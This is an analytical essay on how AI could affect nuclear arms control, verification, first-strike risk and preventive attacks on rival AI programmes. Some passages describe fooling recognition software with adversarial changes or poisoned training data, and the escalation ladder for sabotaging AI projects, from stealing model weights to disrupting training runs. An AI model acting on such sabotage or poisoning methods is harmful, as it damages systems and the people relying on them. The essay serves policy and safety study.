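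The INF talks show that the two sides can come to agree on inspections without any great change in the weapons. In the early 1980s, Washington proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then decided it couldn't accept them itself. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were mostly using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence.

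Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds, which complicates the theory, because a leader who wants a treaty may judge the risks of inspection to be smaller. According to the New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that domestic political change can make arms control possible. The minimum is also partly a political choice. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven, but neither number came from a technical expert, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026).

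### How AI moves the minimum and the maximum

The better AI gets at analyzing a state's own satellite images, the less cooperation that state could need from its rival to verify a nuclear limit. Analysts already have more images than they can look at, and software can compare thousands of them for signs of new construction or moving launchers.

The maximum could fall for much the same reason. B used to know roughly what it needed to hide from inspectors. Now it has to consider what A's software might infer by combining an innocuous detail with satellite images and intercepted messages. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, adds that A can't easily reassure B, because showing how the software works would reveal A's own secrets, and even the software's designers may be unable to explain its output. Daley also notes that A could store the data and analyse it years later with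 better systems than B had expected when it agreed to the inspection.

Both limits may fall, and the window widens only if the minimum falls further than the maximum. Deception could push the minimum back up. A state might generate false satellite images or paint a launcher so that recognition software misidentifies it. Human analysts would probably catch many of these tricks, but checking takes time, and every fake they find gives them a reason to re-examine real images. Vaynman judges that AI makes agreements less likely overall, although it should help those that rely only on each side's own satellites.

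Daley describes a possible spiral in which a state afraid of what AI might infer from its data restricts that data, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the request makes the first state more afraid. Daley is writing about limits on AI training, but the same reasoning would apply to nuclear limits.

The trade-off between monitoring and security is probably worse for China than for Russia. Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that small nuclear forces are harder to monitor while keeping them secure. If an inspection reveals the position of ten launchers, a state with only a few hundred warheads loses a larger share of its deterrent.

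### Golden Dome

A limit on warheads is less attractive to a state if its rival can shoot down the warheads it has left after a first strike. Suppose state A attacks first and 200 of state B's warheads survive. If A has 100 interceptors, each with an even chance of a hit, about 150 of those warheads would get through. If AI helped the interceptors tell warheads from decoys and raised their success rate to 90 per cent, only about 110 would get through. Counting interceptors under a treaty would not reveal this improvement, because A would still have 100.

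Golden Dome is President Trump's programme for a missile shield over the United States. His January 2025 order asked for a design that could stop missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. In September 2026 the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, described a more modest plan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 existing systems should be able to work together against a rogue state's missiles or a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technologies such as directed energy. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

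A shield for leaders could make war less likely, since an enemy gains less from striking first if it can't prevent the order to retaliate. But Moscow and Beijing have reason to doubt that Washington will limit the shield to leaders. The Pentagon has kept the design largely secret and has even refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office. The office estimates that the full shield would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, while Guetlein estimates that his programme will cost $185 billion over ten. Foreign planners who can't tell which version the United States will build may prepare for the larger one.

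There is little public evidence about AI in Golden Dome. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in command and control, the network that links sensors to weapons. The first large tests, including one in New Mexico in June 2026, exercised that network. In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Guetlein's deputy, Brian Gibson, describes checks of software and of the links between sensors and weapons, but doesn't mention AI. AI's role is therefore a stated intention, and how much it would improve the shield is unknown. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the command system might also spread to American forces overseas. That would make it harder for a treaty to treat homeland defence separately.

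Russia and China object to Golden Dome as a whole, and would have the same complaint about a shield that used no AI. In a joint statement of May 2025, they called the shield deeply destabilising and accused Washington of rejecting the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Russia had already begun building weapons to get around American defences. When Putin unveiled the nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo in March 2018, he presented them as answers to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

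### Waiting for a breakthrough

According to the hedging argument, a state that expects AI to improve its defences or its ability to find enemy missiles has little reason to lock in today's balance with a treaty, because it hopes for a stronger position later. A state that expects to fall behind should want limits sooner. Daley applies this reasoning to AI itself, suggesting that a country with a decisive lead would refuse monitoring that its rival would welcome.

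Vaynman and Volpe make two arguments against the general idea that uncertainty about technology prevents agreement. Governments can write flexible treaties, with short terms or withdrawal clauses, and benefit from them in the meantime. Governments have also failed to limit many weapons they understood well.

It is also doubtful that fear of falling behind in AI would make a state accept a limit on nuclear warheads. Such a state may want limits on missile defence and surveillance, but it may also want more missiles as insurance against both, which could lead it to refuse a warhead limit.

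A country's position in the AI race only partly explains its stance on nuclear limits. The United States leads in AI and let New START lapse, while Russia, which is well behind, offered to keep the limits. China is also behind the United States, yet it refuses to negotiate. All three had other reasons, chiefly the size of China's arsenal. Russia's offer was for only one year, so accepting it would have constrained Washington very little even if an AI breakthrough had been close. A government that wanted to keep its options open might still have refused, but that is a poor explanation for Washington's decision.

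### What AI could do for verification

AI may also make limits easier to agree, because it could reduce the need for inspectors. Morić and Korda propose that Washington and Moscow keep New START's limits, resume data exchanges and help each other's satellites check compliance, an approach they call "cooperative technical means". The inspecting side would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the silo door as a satellite passed. The host could also uncover a missile's nose so that the other side could count the objects that carry its warheads.

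AI would be used mainly at air bases. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night, and software would use these images to find, classify and count the bombers. The software would then direct a higher-resolution optical satellite to read a code painted on each aircraft. Morić and Korda illustrate the first step with 2020 radar images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base.

Satellites cannot distinguish a real warhead from a dummy, so the scheme's count gives only an upper bound. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres can show the inside of an open missile tube on a submarine, but in one case Morić and Korda could not tell whether the bumps inside were missile canisters or protective seals. American spy satellites have a resolution of about 10 centimetres or better, as outsiders learned in 2019 when Trump posted one of their images on Twitter. Morić and Korda concede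 that confidence would at first be lower than with inspectors on the ground.

Published accuracy figures come mostly from older, general-purpose tests. *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (2020) describes a system that sorted objects and facilities into 63 classes with 83 per cent accuracy, reaching at least 95 per cent on 15 of them. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) reports that the best entry in a 2018 contest run by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit scored 29 per cent on a standard measure of detection that is very roughly comparable to accuracy. The same paper reports a 95 per cent detection rate on a narrower task, finding excavators at an airport construction site.

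Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these scores are weak evidence of how well today's best systems would perform. Treaty monitoring would resemble the excavator test more than the contest, because inspectors would know which aircraft to look for and roughly where. But the excavator test did not measure how well a system finds objects that someone is trying to hide.

Even highly accurate software can produce many false alarms, because violations are rare. If software caught 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of compliant sites, it would flag about 50 compliant sites among 1,000 sites with one violation. At New START's rate of eighteen inspections a year, checking them all would take almost three years. A second, independent check with the same error rates would reduce the 50 to two or three. AI would therefore be more useful for planning inspections,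 with people or other sensors examining whatever it flags, than for declaring that a state has cheated.

The need for such planning would grow if a treaty covered every warhead. The Federation of American Scientists warns that including stored and shorter-range weapons would add so many sites that inspecting them all might be too expensive and disruptive. Anomaly detection could also use sources other than satellites. New Paradigms Forum's *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena* describes hypothetical software that would search scientific journals for researchers who have suddenly stopped publishing, a possible sign of secret weapons work.

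Nuclear testing is another candidate, since Washington suspects Russia and China of very small tests. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) proposes using machine learning to estimate the size of such a test from the gamma rays given off by its debris. It suggests that a limit equivalent to about one gram of TNT would make tests useless for designing new warheads, at least for states without much weapons expertise. The method would work better if inspectors knew how much plutonium the experiment used and how thick the containment vessel was, but a government might consider those details too sensitive to share.

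Engineers can sometimes raise the maximum instead. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that checks whether a warhead is genuine by passing neutrons through it and counting them in only a few energy bands. This reveals less about the design than a full spectrum would. The device uses simple analogue circuits and no AI, which may be an advantage. Vaynman points out that the inspected side can more easily know what the other is collecting when the technology is old and familiar.

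### What has happened so far

Several nuclear powers have said that humans will control nuclear decisions, but Russia has resisted doing so on the ground that nobody can verify the use of AI in nuclear command, according to *Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world* (Rodgers and Horschig, 2026). This is the closest a nuclear power has come to a countability objection, and it concerns AI rather than missiles. The United States and China got past the verification problem in 2024 by making the promise without any verification.

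Remote monitoring has already been tested once in practice. After Russia suspended New START, the State Department had to judge Russian compliance without inspections, and it was more confident about large breaches than small ones. The department did not say how much AI contributed to its judgements.

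## Whether AI could expose missiles and submarines to a first strike

A state can protect its nuclear missiles by putting them in hardened silos or by hiding them. Adversaries know where the silos are, so as missiles have become more accurate, hardening has become less useful and hiding more important. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that move between concealed sites. Russia, China and the United States all have missile submarines, and Britain relies on them entirely. If AI could find these hidden weapons, a country could lose its second-strike capability.

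### From a sensor to a target

To destroy a hidden launcher, an attacker has to collect sensor data, detect an object in it, identify the object as a launcher, track it while it moves, pass its location to a weapon, and hit it. Every step has to work, so the chances multiply. If each of the six steps works 95 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys about 74 launchers in 100 (0.95⁶) and about 26 survive. If AI made identification perfect and changed nothing else, about 23 would still survive. To leave only one, the attacker would need every step to work about 99.8 per cent of the time.

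Satellites with ordinary cameras can't photograph the ground when it is dark or cloudy, and better software can't recover a picture that cloud has blocked. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that these satellites can photograph the ground for about 30 per cent of all hours. A year's weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases showed all four in clear daylight at the same time for only 64 hours out of 8,760.

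Radar doesn't have this problem, and radar satellites have become much cheaper. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. It would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each covers ground roughly a hundred times more slowly than a satellite in the 2007 study, so matching that system would take about 2,100 of them, at $10–21 billion excluding launch. The comparison is crude, but a rich country could probably now afford the kind of coverage that Congress once rejected as too expensive.

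AI adds most to detection and identification, because it can work through the backlog of images. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that China parades its missile launchers in public, which provides plenty of pictures for training software. Winter-Levy thinks such software could shrink the area an attacker has to search, and then bombard, by orders of magnitude. The Pentagon was already funding such research in 2018.

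A defender can disguise its launchers, which works even if the attacker has perfect imagery. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Hundreds of thousands of real lorries used the same roads. A defender can also build decoy launchers and use generative AI to produce fake radio traffic for them. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

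Neural networks can also misclassify an image because of changes that no person would notice. The same changes often cause errors in other networks, so the defender doesn't need a copy of the attacker's software. Horowitz and colleagues add that someone who can tamper with a system's training data can make it learn the wrong thing. A defender can also save its best deception methods for wartime, so the attacker's software has no examples of them to learn from.

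A US Air Force experiment shows how target-recognition software can overestimate its own accuracy. Engineers trained the software on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slanting angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent. The result became public in 2021, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to today's systems. The overconfidence is harder to dismiss, because an attacker can't check the software's estimate against launchers that nobody has found.

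Tracking a mobile launcher is harder than finding it because it can move after each sighting. Ten minutes after being seen, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After thirty minutes, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China, the area grows to about 2,800 square kilometres. Roads and terrain make the real area smaller. AI can cut the delay between taking an image and reporting a location, but it can't shorten the missile's flight. The American company Planet, whose pictures revealed China's new silos, claims to photograph all the world's land every day, according to Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program*. Daily pictures are enough to locate a silo, but a mobile launcher can cross a province between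 one picture and the next.

Launchers can also move in short bursts at night, hide in tunnels, or drive under netting stretched over the road. None of this requires advanced technology. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could persistently track China's DF-31 missiles if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But Li also concluded that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, because the United States had so many warheads to use against them.

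Automation can pass a location to a weapon in seconds. But the attacker still needs enough weapons, and they must hit mobile launchers, silos and submarines at nearly the same time, without a rehearsal. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot interceptors failed at first because Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and the debris confused the software. Engineers needed eleven modifications to fix the problem, and a country that had just launched a nuclear first strike would not have time to make any.

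### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains how false alarms limit the benefit of better processing. Sonar software decides many thousands or even millions of times an hour whether a sound is a target or noise. If it makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a target once in ten thousand, it produces 100 false alarms an hour. Operators can make it less sensitive, but then it misses quiet submarines. Submarines are also getting quieter and the oceans noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

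Stefanick works through a hypothetical search with assumptions chosen to favour the attacker. Ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. The attackers know which fifth of the area each target is in, and two of them search each fifth. Each attack submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour, detects everything within 10 kilometres, has no false alarms and meets no opposition.

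Each pair covers its area in about 63 days, and by then it would certainly have found a stationary submarine. A moving one can wander into water that the pair has already searched, so the chance of finding it after *t* days is about

1 − *e*^(−*t*/63)

After 180 days the searchers have about a 95 per cent chance of having found any given submarine, and a 77 per cent chance of having found all five. After 60 days the chance of having found all five is only about 10 per cent. If AI doubled the detection range, each pair would sweep twice the area in an hour, and the 60-day chance would rise to about 45 per cent. The search would still be far too slow for a surprise attack. The searchers would also have to stay with each submarine they found until they had found the rest. For this reason Stefanick thinks an attacker would have to start trailing the submarines in peacetime, as they leave port,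 when the submarines' own navy is best placed to spot a follower.

American submarines patrol areas about ten times larger, so a similar search for them would take about ten times as long. AI that improved everyone's sonar equally would therefore threaten Russia and China more than the United States. But Russia and China keep their missile submarines near home, where they can install permanent sensors on the seabed and learn what the local water normally sounds like. Stefanick expects neural networks, which benefit from such data, to help defenders in these waters more than intruders. Defenders can also use cheap decoys, such as a recording of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker.

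Researchers disagree more about searching from space. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests that a large constellation of satellites could sweep the oceans, using radar to spot the surface wakes of moving submarines and lasers to detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might see if it already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots 100 metres down raises no detectable waves, so even AI that can pick a faint signal out of noise would have no wake to find. Lasers don't depend on a wake, but they do need clear weather. Pimpale accepts that only underwater drones could follow a submarine consistently once a satellite had found it. The drones would need to report without giving themselves away, and Stefanick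 finds that the number an attacker would need depends more on the short range of covert underwater communication than on how far a drone can travel.

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) are more pessimistic. *Transparent Oceans?* warns that countering new detection methods may prove "insuperable". There is some historical support for this view. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy all Soviet nuclear forces at once.

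### How many launchers would survive

Let *N* be the number of launchers and *p* the chance that an attack destroys each one. If whether one launcher is destroyed doesn't affect the chance of destroying another, the average number of survivors is *N*(1 − *p*), and the chance that none survives is *p*^*N*.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Launchers needed for 10 survivors on average |
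| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 20 | negligible | 50 |
| 0.90 | 10 | about 1 in 38,000 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | 200 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 1,000 |

Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, an attacker facing 100 launchers would more likely than not miss at least one. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one.

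The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because the same software would be looking for every launcher and one successful deception could hide them all. Suppose *p* is 0.99 but there is also a 10 per cent chance that tracking fails completely. The average number of survivors rises from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or about 11. The attacker would face a launcher or two nine times out of ten, but all 100 one time in ten.

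Shared weaknesses can hurt the defender too. Suppose a state has 100 launchers at *p* = 0.90, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they all give off the same signal and the attacker has learned to recognise it. The average number of survivors falls only from 10 to 9, but the chance of losing everything rises from 1 in 38,000 to 1 in 10. A state can reduce this risk by having several kinds of weapon, since a flaw in its trucks is unlikely to affect its submarines.

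The last column of the table shows how better tracking could make a treaty harder to accept. A state that wants ten launchers to survive needs 50 when *p* is 0.80, 200 when *p* is 0.95, and 1,000 when *p* is 0.99. The last figure is more than the 700 deployed missiles and bombers that New START allowed. A government that expects *p* to rise may therefore reject a ceiling that would be safe today.

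The damage ten survivors could do depends on what they are. A truck carries one missile, whereas a submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker could also try to shoot down whatever the survivors launched. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates that doing so from orbit would take several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat. These would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars upfront and need regular replacement as they fell out of orbit. Stein and colleagues argue that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

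### When striking first looks better than waiting

A leader in a crisis doesn't need a perfect first strike to be tempted by one. Suppose that a state expects to lose *L*₁ if it attacks first and *L*₂ if the enemy does, and that its leaders put the chance of an enemy attack at *q*. If they wait and no attack comes, they lose nothing. Striking first then has the lower expected loss when

*L*₁ < *q* × *L*₂

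Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of destruction if it were attacked first, and 40 if it struck first, because many enemy missiles would survive to retaliate. Striking first looks better only if its leaders think an enemy attack is more than 40 per cent likely. If better tracking cuts the loss from striking first to 10, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. A much weaker suspicion of attack would then be enough to make striking first look better, even though the enemy's intentions were no worse than before.

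Doubt about the technology raises the threshold again. If there is a 10 per cent chance that tracking fails and the attacker suffers the full loss of 100, the expected loss from striking first is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. Leaders would then need to think an attack at least 19 per cent likely for a first strike to make sense.

The other side can make the same calculation, which raises its own estimate of *q*. It may send its launchers out of their bases for safety, and the rival may take this as preparation for war. Fetter and Sankaran point out that an attacker that noticed the launchers were about to leave could strike them at their known bases, without being able to track them in the field. Watching a garrison for unusual activity is much easier for AI than following a hundred trucks through forests and tunnels, so a strike before the launchers disperse seems the more realistic danger.

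The inequality includes only two choices, but leaders can also disperse their forces or telephone the other side. It also gives no weight to the killing of millions of foreigners. For several years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet no president used that advantage to attack the Soviet Union.

### The counterforce debate

Lieber and Press, who made a case for better American counterforce in 2017, think nuclear powers have kept competing partly because their weapons have become harder to hide. If deterrence were permanent, these countries would have much less to compete about. The argument rests on more accurate missiles and better sensors, so it doesn't depend on AI.

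Pimpale's argument about AI is unusual because it is mostly about cost, with the recognition of trucks in photographs playing only a small part. Pimpale argues that nuclear forces have survived because the equipment for destroying them was too expensive, and that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then build radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could build missiles. Pimpale observes that defence is uneconomic if it takes a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but would become worthwhile if the interceptor cost $100,000.

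That example requires costs to fall a hundredfold. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Pimpale's evidence on costs supports a smaller fall. At two American launch companies, research and overheads make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending, so if AI reduced both to nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut is possible, but it would also require large savings in manufacturing and materials. Pimpale expects some savings there, because much of the price of a component pays for design and testing, and because weapons involve more paperwork than commercial products.

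A programme on that scale would also be visible for years. 80,000 Hours' other guest, Nikita Lalwani, who used to work on technology competition with China at the White House, doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese weapon. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy. Lalwani cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that AI may improve deception as much as it improves detection. Geist also suggests that some of the search problems may be impossible for any computer to solve, though Winter-Levy is not sure about going that far.

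For decades China's arsenal was small enough that a well-executed American strike might have destroyed it. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang argues that China relied on Washington never being certain such a strike would succeed. If so, better American tracking would threaten China even without reaching 99 per cent, because it would make Washington more confident of success.

Much of the dispute is about how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. According to the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, an attack that destroys 90 per cent of an arsenal is still a catastrophe for the attacker, because the remaining 10 per cent can destroy its cities. Advocates of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a country able to limit its losses can make more credible threats. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore matters a great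 deal to them, but little under the classic theory as long as any launchers survive. Better sensors cannot settle which view is right, but damage limitation has long been US policy, so Chinese planners have to prepare for it.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect countermeasures to keep up if AI improves gradually, but are much less confident if it improves very quickly. A rival would have years of warning about new satellites and undersea sensors, but none about better software for analysing data a country already collects, so it may not know that it has anything to fix. This is probably the pessimists' strongest argument, and also the one for which outsiders would see the least evidence.

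Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept for the sake of argument that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most competent people at every mental task, might let one country overwhelm the rest. They argue that racing towards it would then increase nuclear instability, partly because rivals would have a reason to attack before the leader built it. They also question whether the winner would dominate. According to the Australian National University's outline of a talk, *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?* (2023), the Australian scholar Ben Zala shares some of the pessimists' worries but insists on considering AI alongside all the other non-nuclear weapons that can threaten nuclear forces. Zala also looks for ways AI could make nuclear relationships more stable.

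Even if the sceptics are right that second-strike forces will survive, states may take dangerous steps to protect them, such as driving launchers faster, which makes accidents more likely, or letting lower-ranking officers order a launch in case an attack cuts off their leaders. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress affect how much risk countries will accept when they bring AI into nuclear forces. A state could therefore take these precautions against an AI capability that its rival never acquires.

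### China's build-up

In September 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, formally declared that China had achieved a "strategic breakout", meaning an expansion rapid enough to allow a change of strategy. In testimony reproduced by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), Richard called the growth of China's nuclear forces "breathtaking" and its intentions opaque. Although the growth has been observed, the reasons for it are mostly inferred.

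Fear of a disarming strike would explain much of China's nuclear buildup. Its arsenal has roughly doubled in five years. If its launchers also doubled, the same number would survive on average even if an American attack could destroy 95 per cent of them instead of 90. A state that expected its rival's tracking to improve that much would have reason to build at about this rate. More silos also force an attacker to use more warheads. At two warheads per silo, an attack on 300 silos would take 600, well over a third of the number New START allowed the United States to deploy.

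Concern about US missile defence would explain much of the same behaviour, and there is better evidence for it. Richard singled out a test in which an intercontinental missile carried a hypersonic glider part of the way round the world. Such a weapon can approach from an unexpected direction and fly too low for the interceptors that defend the United States, but it does not help hide the launcher before it fires. China's objections to Golden Dome also support this explanation, and Chatham House suggests that Beijing might be willing to talk about the shield.

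Other analysts give political reasons for the build-up. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment has argued that Chinese leaders expect a larger arsenal to make Washington treat China with more respect. It might also discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. These explanations are compatible with one another and with some worry about AI. But AI isn't needed to explain the build-up, and no Chinese official appears to have given it as the reason.

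China's surveillance is improving too. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling 2026) examines whether the US Army and Marine Corps could keep their new mobile launchers hidden from the Chinese military. Those launchers carry conventional missiles, so the question doesn't directly concern nuclear deterrence. But American forces now also need to hide mobile launchers, which gives them a reason to get better at it.

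### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that its security service, the SBU, had smuggled into Russia in lorries. The SBU said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which perhaps 10 were destroyed. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles, so this was a rare attack on part of a major power's nuclear force.

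AI seems to have had a supporting role. According to the SBU, operators flew the drones remotely, and some switched to AI guidance along a planned route when they lost their signal. Ukraine had reportedly trained the software on old Soviet bombers in a museum. The SBU had an obvious interest in advertising its technology, and it did not specify in its account how many hits depended on AI.

The attack is weak evidence that AI can find hidden weapons, because the bombers were parked in the open at bases visible in commercial satellite pictures. Ukraine hardly had to track them. The attack is much better evidence for Zala's point about non-nuclear weapons. Drones costing a few thousand dollars or less destroyed aircraft that Russia no longer builds, without passing through the missile warning system that both sides developed during the Cold War. Russia still had its silos, mobile launchers and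 submarines, and it retaliated with conventional missiles and drones.

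## Preventive attack on a rival's AI programme

A country might attack a rival that is about to build a far more powerful AI, even if no existing AI can find the country's missiles. Such an attack would be preventive, because it aims to prevent a future shift in power, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to a strike that seems imminent. Writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" for both. The feared system is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) presents conflicting views on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance, and on whether the race itself is more dangerous than the ambiguous period just before anyone has AGI.

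### The commitment problem

A state with a decisive lead in AI could promise not to use it against its rivals, but they could not hold it to that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Suppose that states A and B divide benefits worth 100 a year, that their leaders look ten years ahead, and that from next year A will have an AI system that leaves B defenceless. If B fights this year, it can expect to secure half of the ten-year total, or 500, minus the cost of the war. If B does not fight, A can give it all of this year's 100 but cannot bind itself to share anything in the other nine years. B therefore does better by fighting whenever the war would cost it less than 400.

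Both states would be better off splitting the benefits evenly without a war, and A may sincerely intend to do that. But its leaders could change their minds, or lose office, once B can no longer punish them. B would lose far more than 400 on this scale in a nuclear war, so it would normally put up with its decline. But B might still attack if its leaders wrongly believe they can wreck A's AI programme without starting a nuclear war.

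In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney considers how the United States might reassure China. Washington could instruct its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any successor AI that lacked this rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint. A United States sure of winning any conflict might still leave China alone, because the war could be expensive and some Chinese warheads might survive to hit American cities.

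Leaders' beliefs about AI may affect the risk of a preventive attack more than AI's actual capabilities do. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that raise or lower the pressure to attack. The newsletter Import AI concludes from their work that experts who convince leaders that AI will change the world may also make an attack more likely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger might either make preventive action more tempting or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

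*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after a hypothetical AGI breakthrough. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. People may be bolder in an exercise than they would be in office, but the theory predicts this link between belief and advice.

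### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this danger. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that the prospect of sabotage could deter it from trying. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* applies the same reasoning to Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first and so has a strong reason to stop others.

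MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction rests on AI projects being easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The recommendation is that governments make the threat orderly by agreeing on which developments are unacceptable, setting out a ladder of responses, allowing some inspection, and not fortifying their own projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout.

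The table combines the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* with examples from Delaney and from the wider argument. It also adds one way each step could lead to a worse one.

| Step | Example | How it could lead further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage | Stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system | The spies find that the rival is closer to superintelligence than they thought |
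| Covert sabotage | Paying criminals to cut a data centre's cables | The rival repairs the damage and tightens security |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupting a training run | The rival moves its work to computers that hackers can't reach |
| Conventional strike | Firing missiles at data centres and power supplies | People die, and the rival hits back at military targets |
| Nuclear use | Exploding a weapon high above the country to destroy electronics | The rival retaliates with nuclear weapons |

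The step from espionage to sabotage is small, and governments already accept a good deal of both. A conventional strike, by contrast, would make nuclear war a serious possibility. China's missiles that can reach the American mainland were built for nuclear warheads, and radar can't show what an incoming missile is carrying. American leaders would have perhaps half an hour to decide whether the target was a data centre or their own missile silos. Delaney adds that AI computing is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack may seem more hostile than the attacker intended.

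Mutual assured destruction threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject the criticism that a victim might not know who sabotaged it, because the project would still have failed.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that MAIM has no clear red line. Unlike a nuclear explosion, AI progress is gradual, and Washington could keep adding computers and lengthening training runs without ever giving Beijing an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They add that vague threats can also work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining the threshold, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is only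 partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas an outsider would struggle to tell fully automated research from the AI-assisted research that companies already do.

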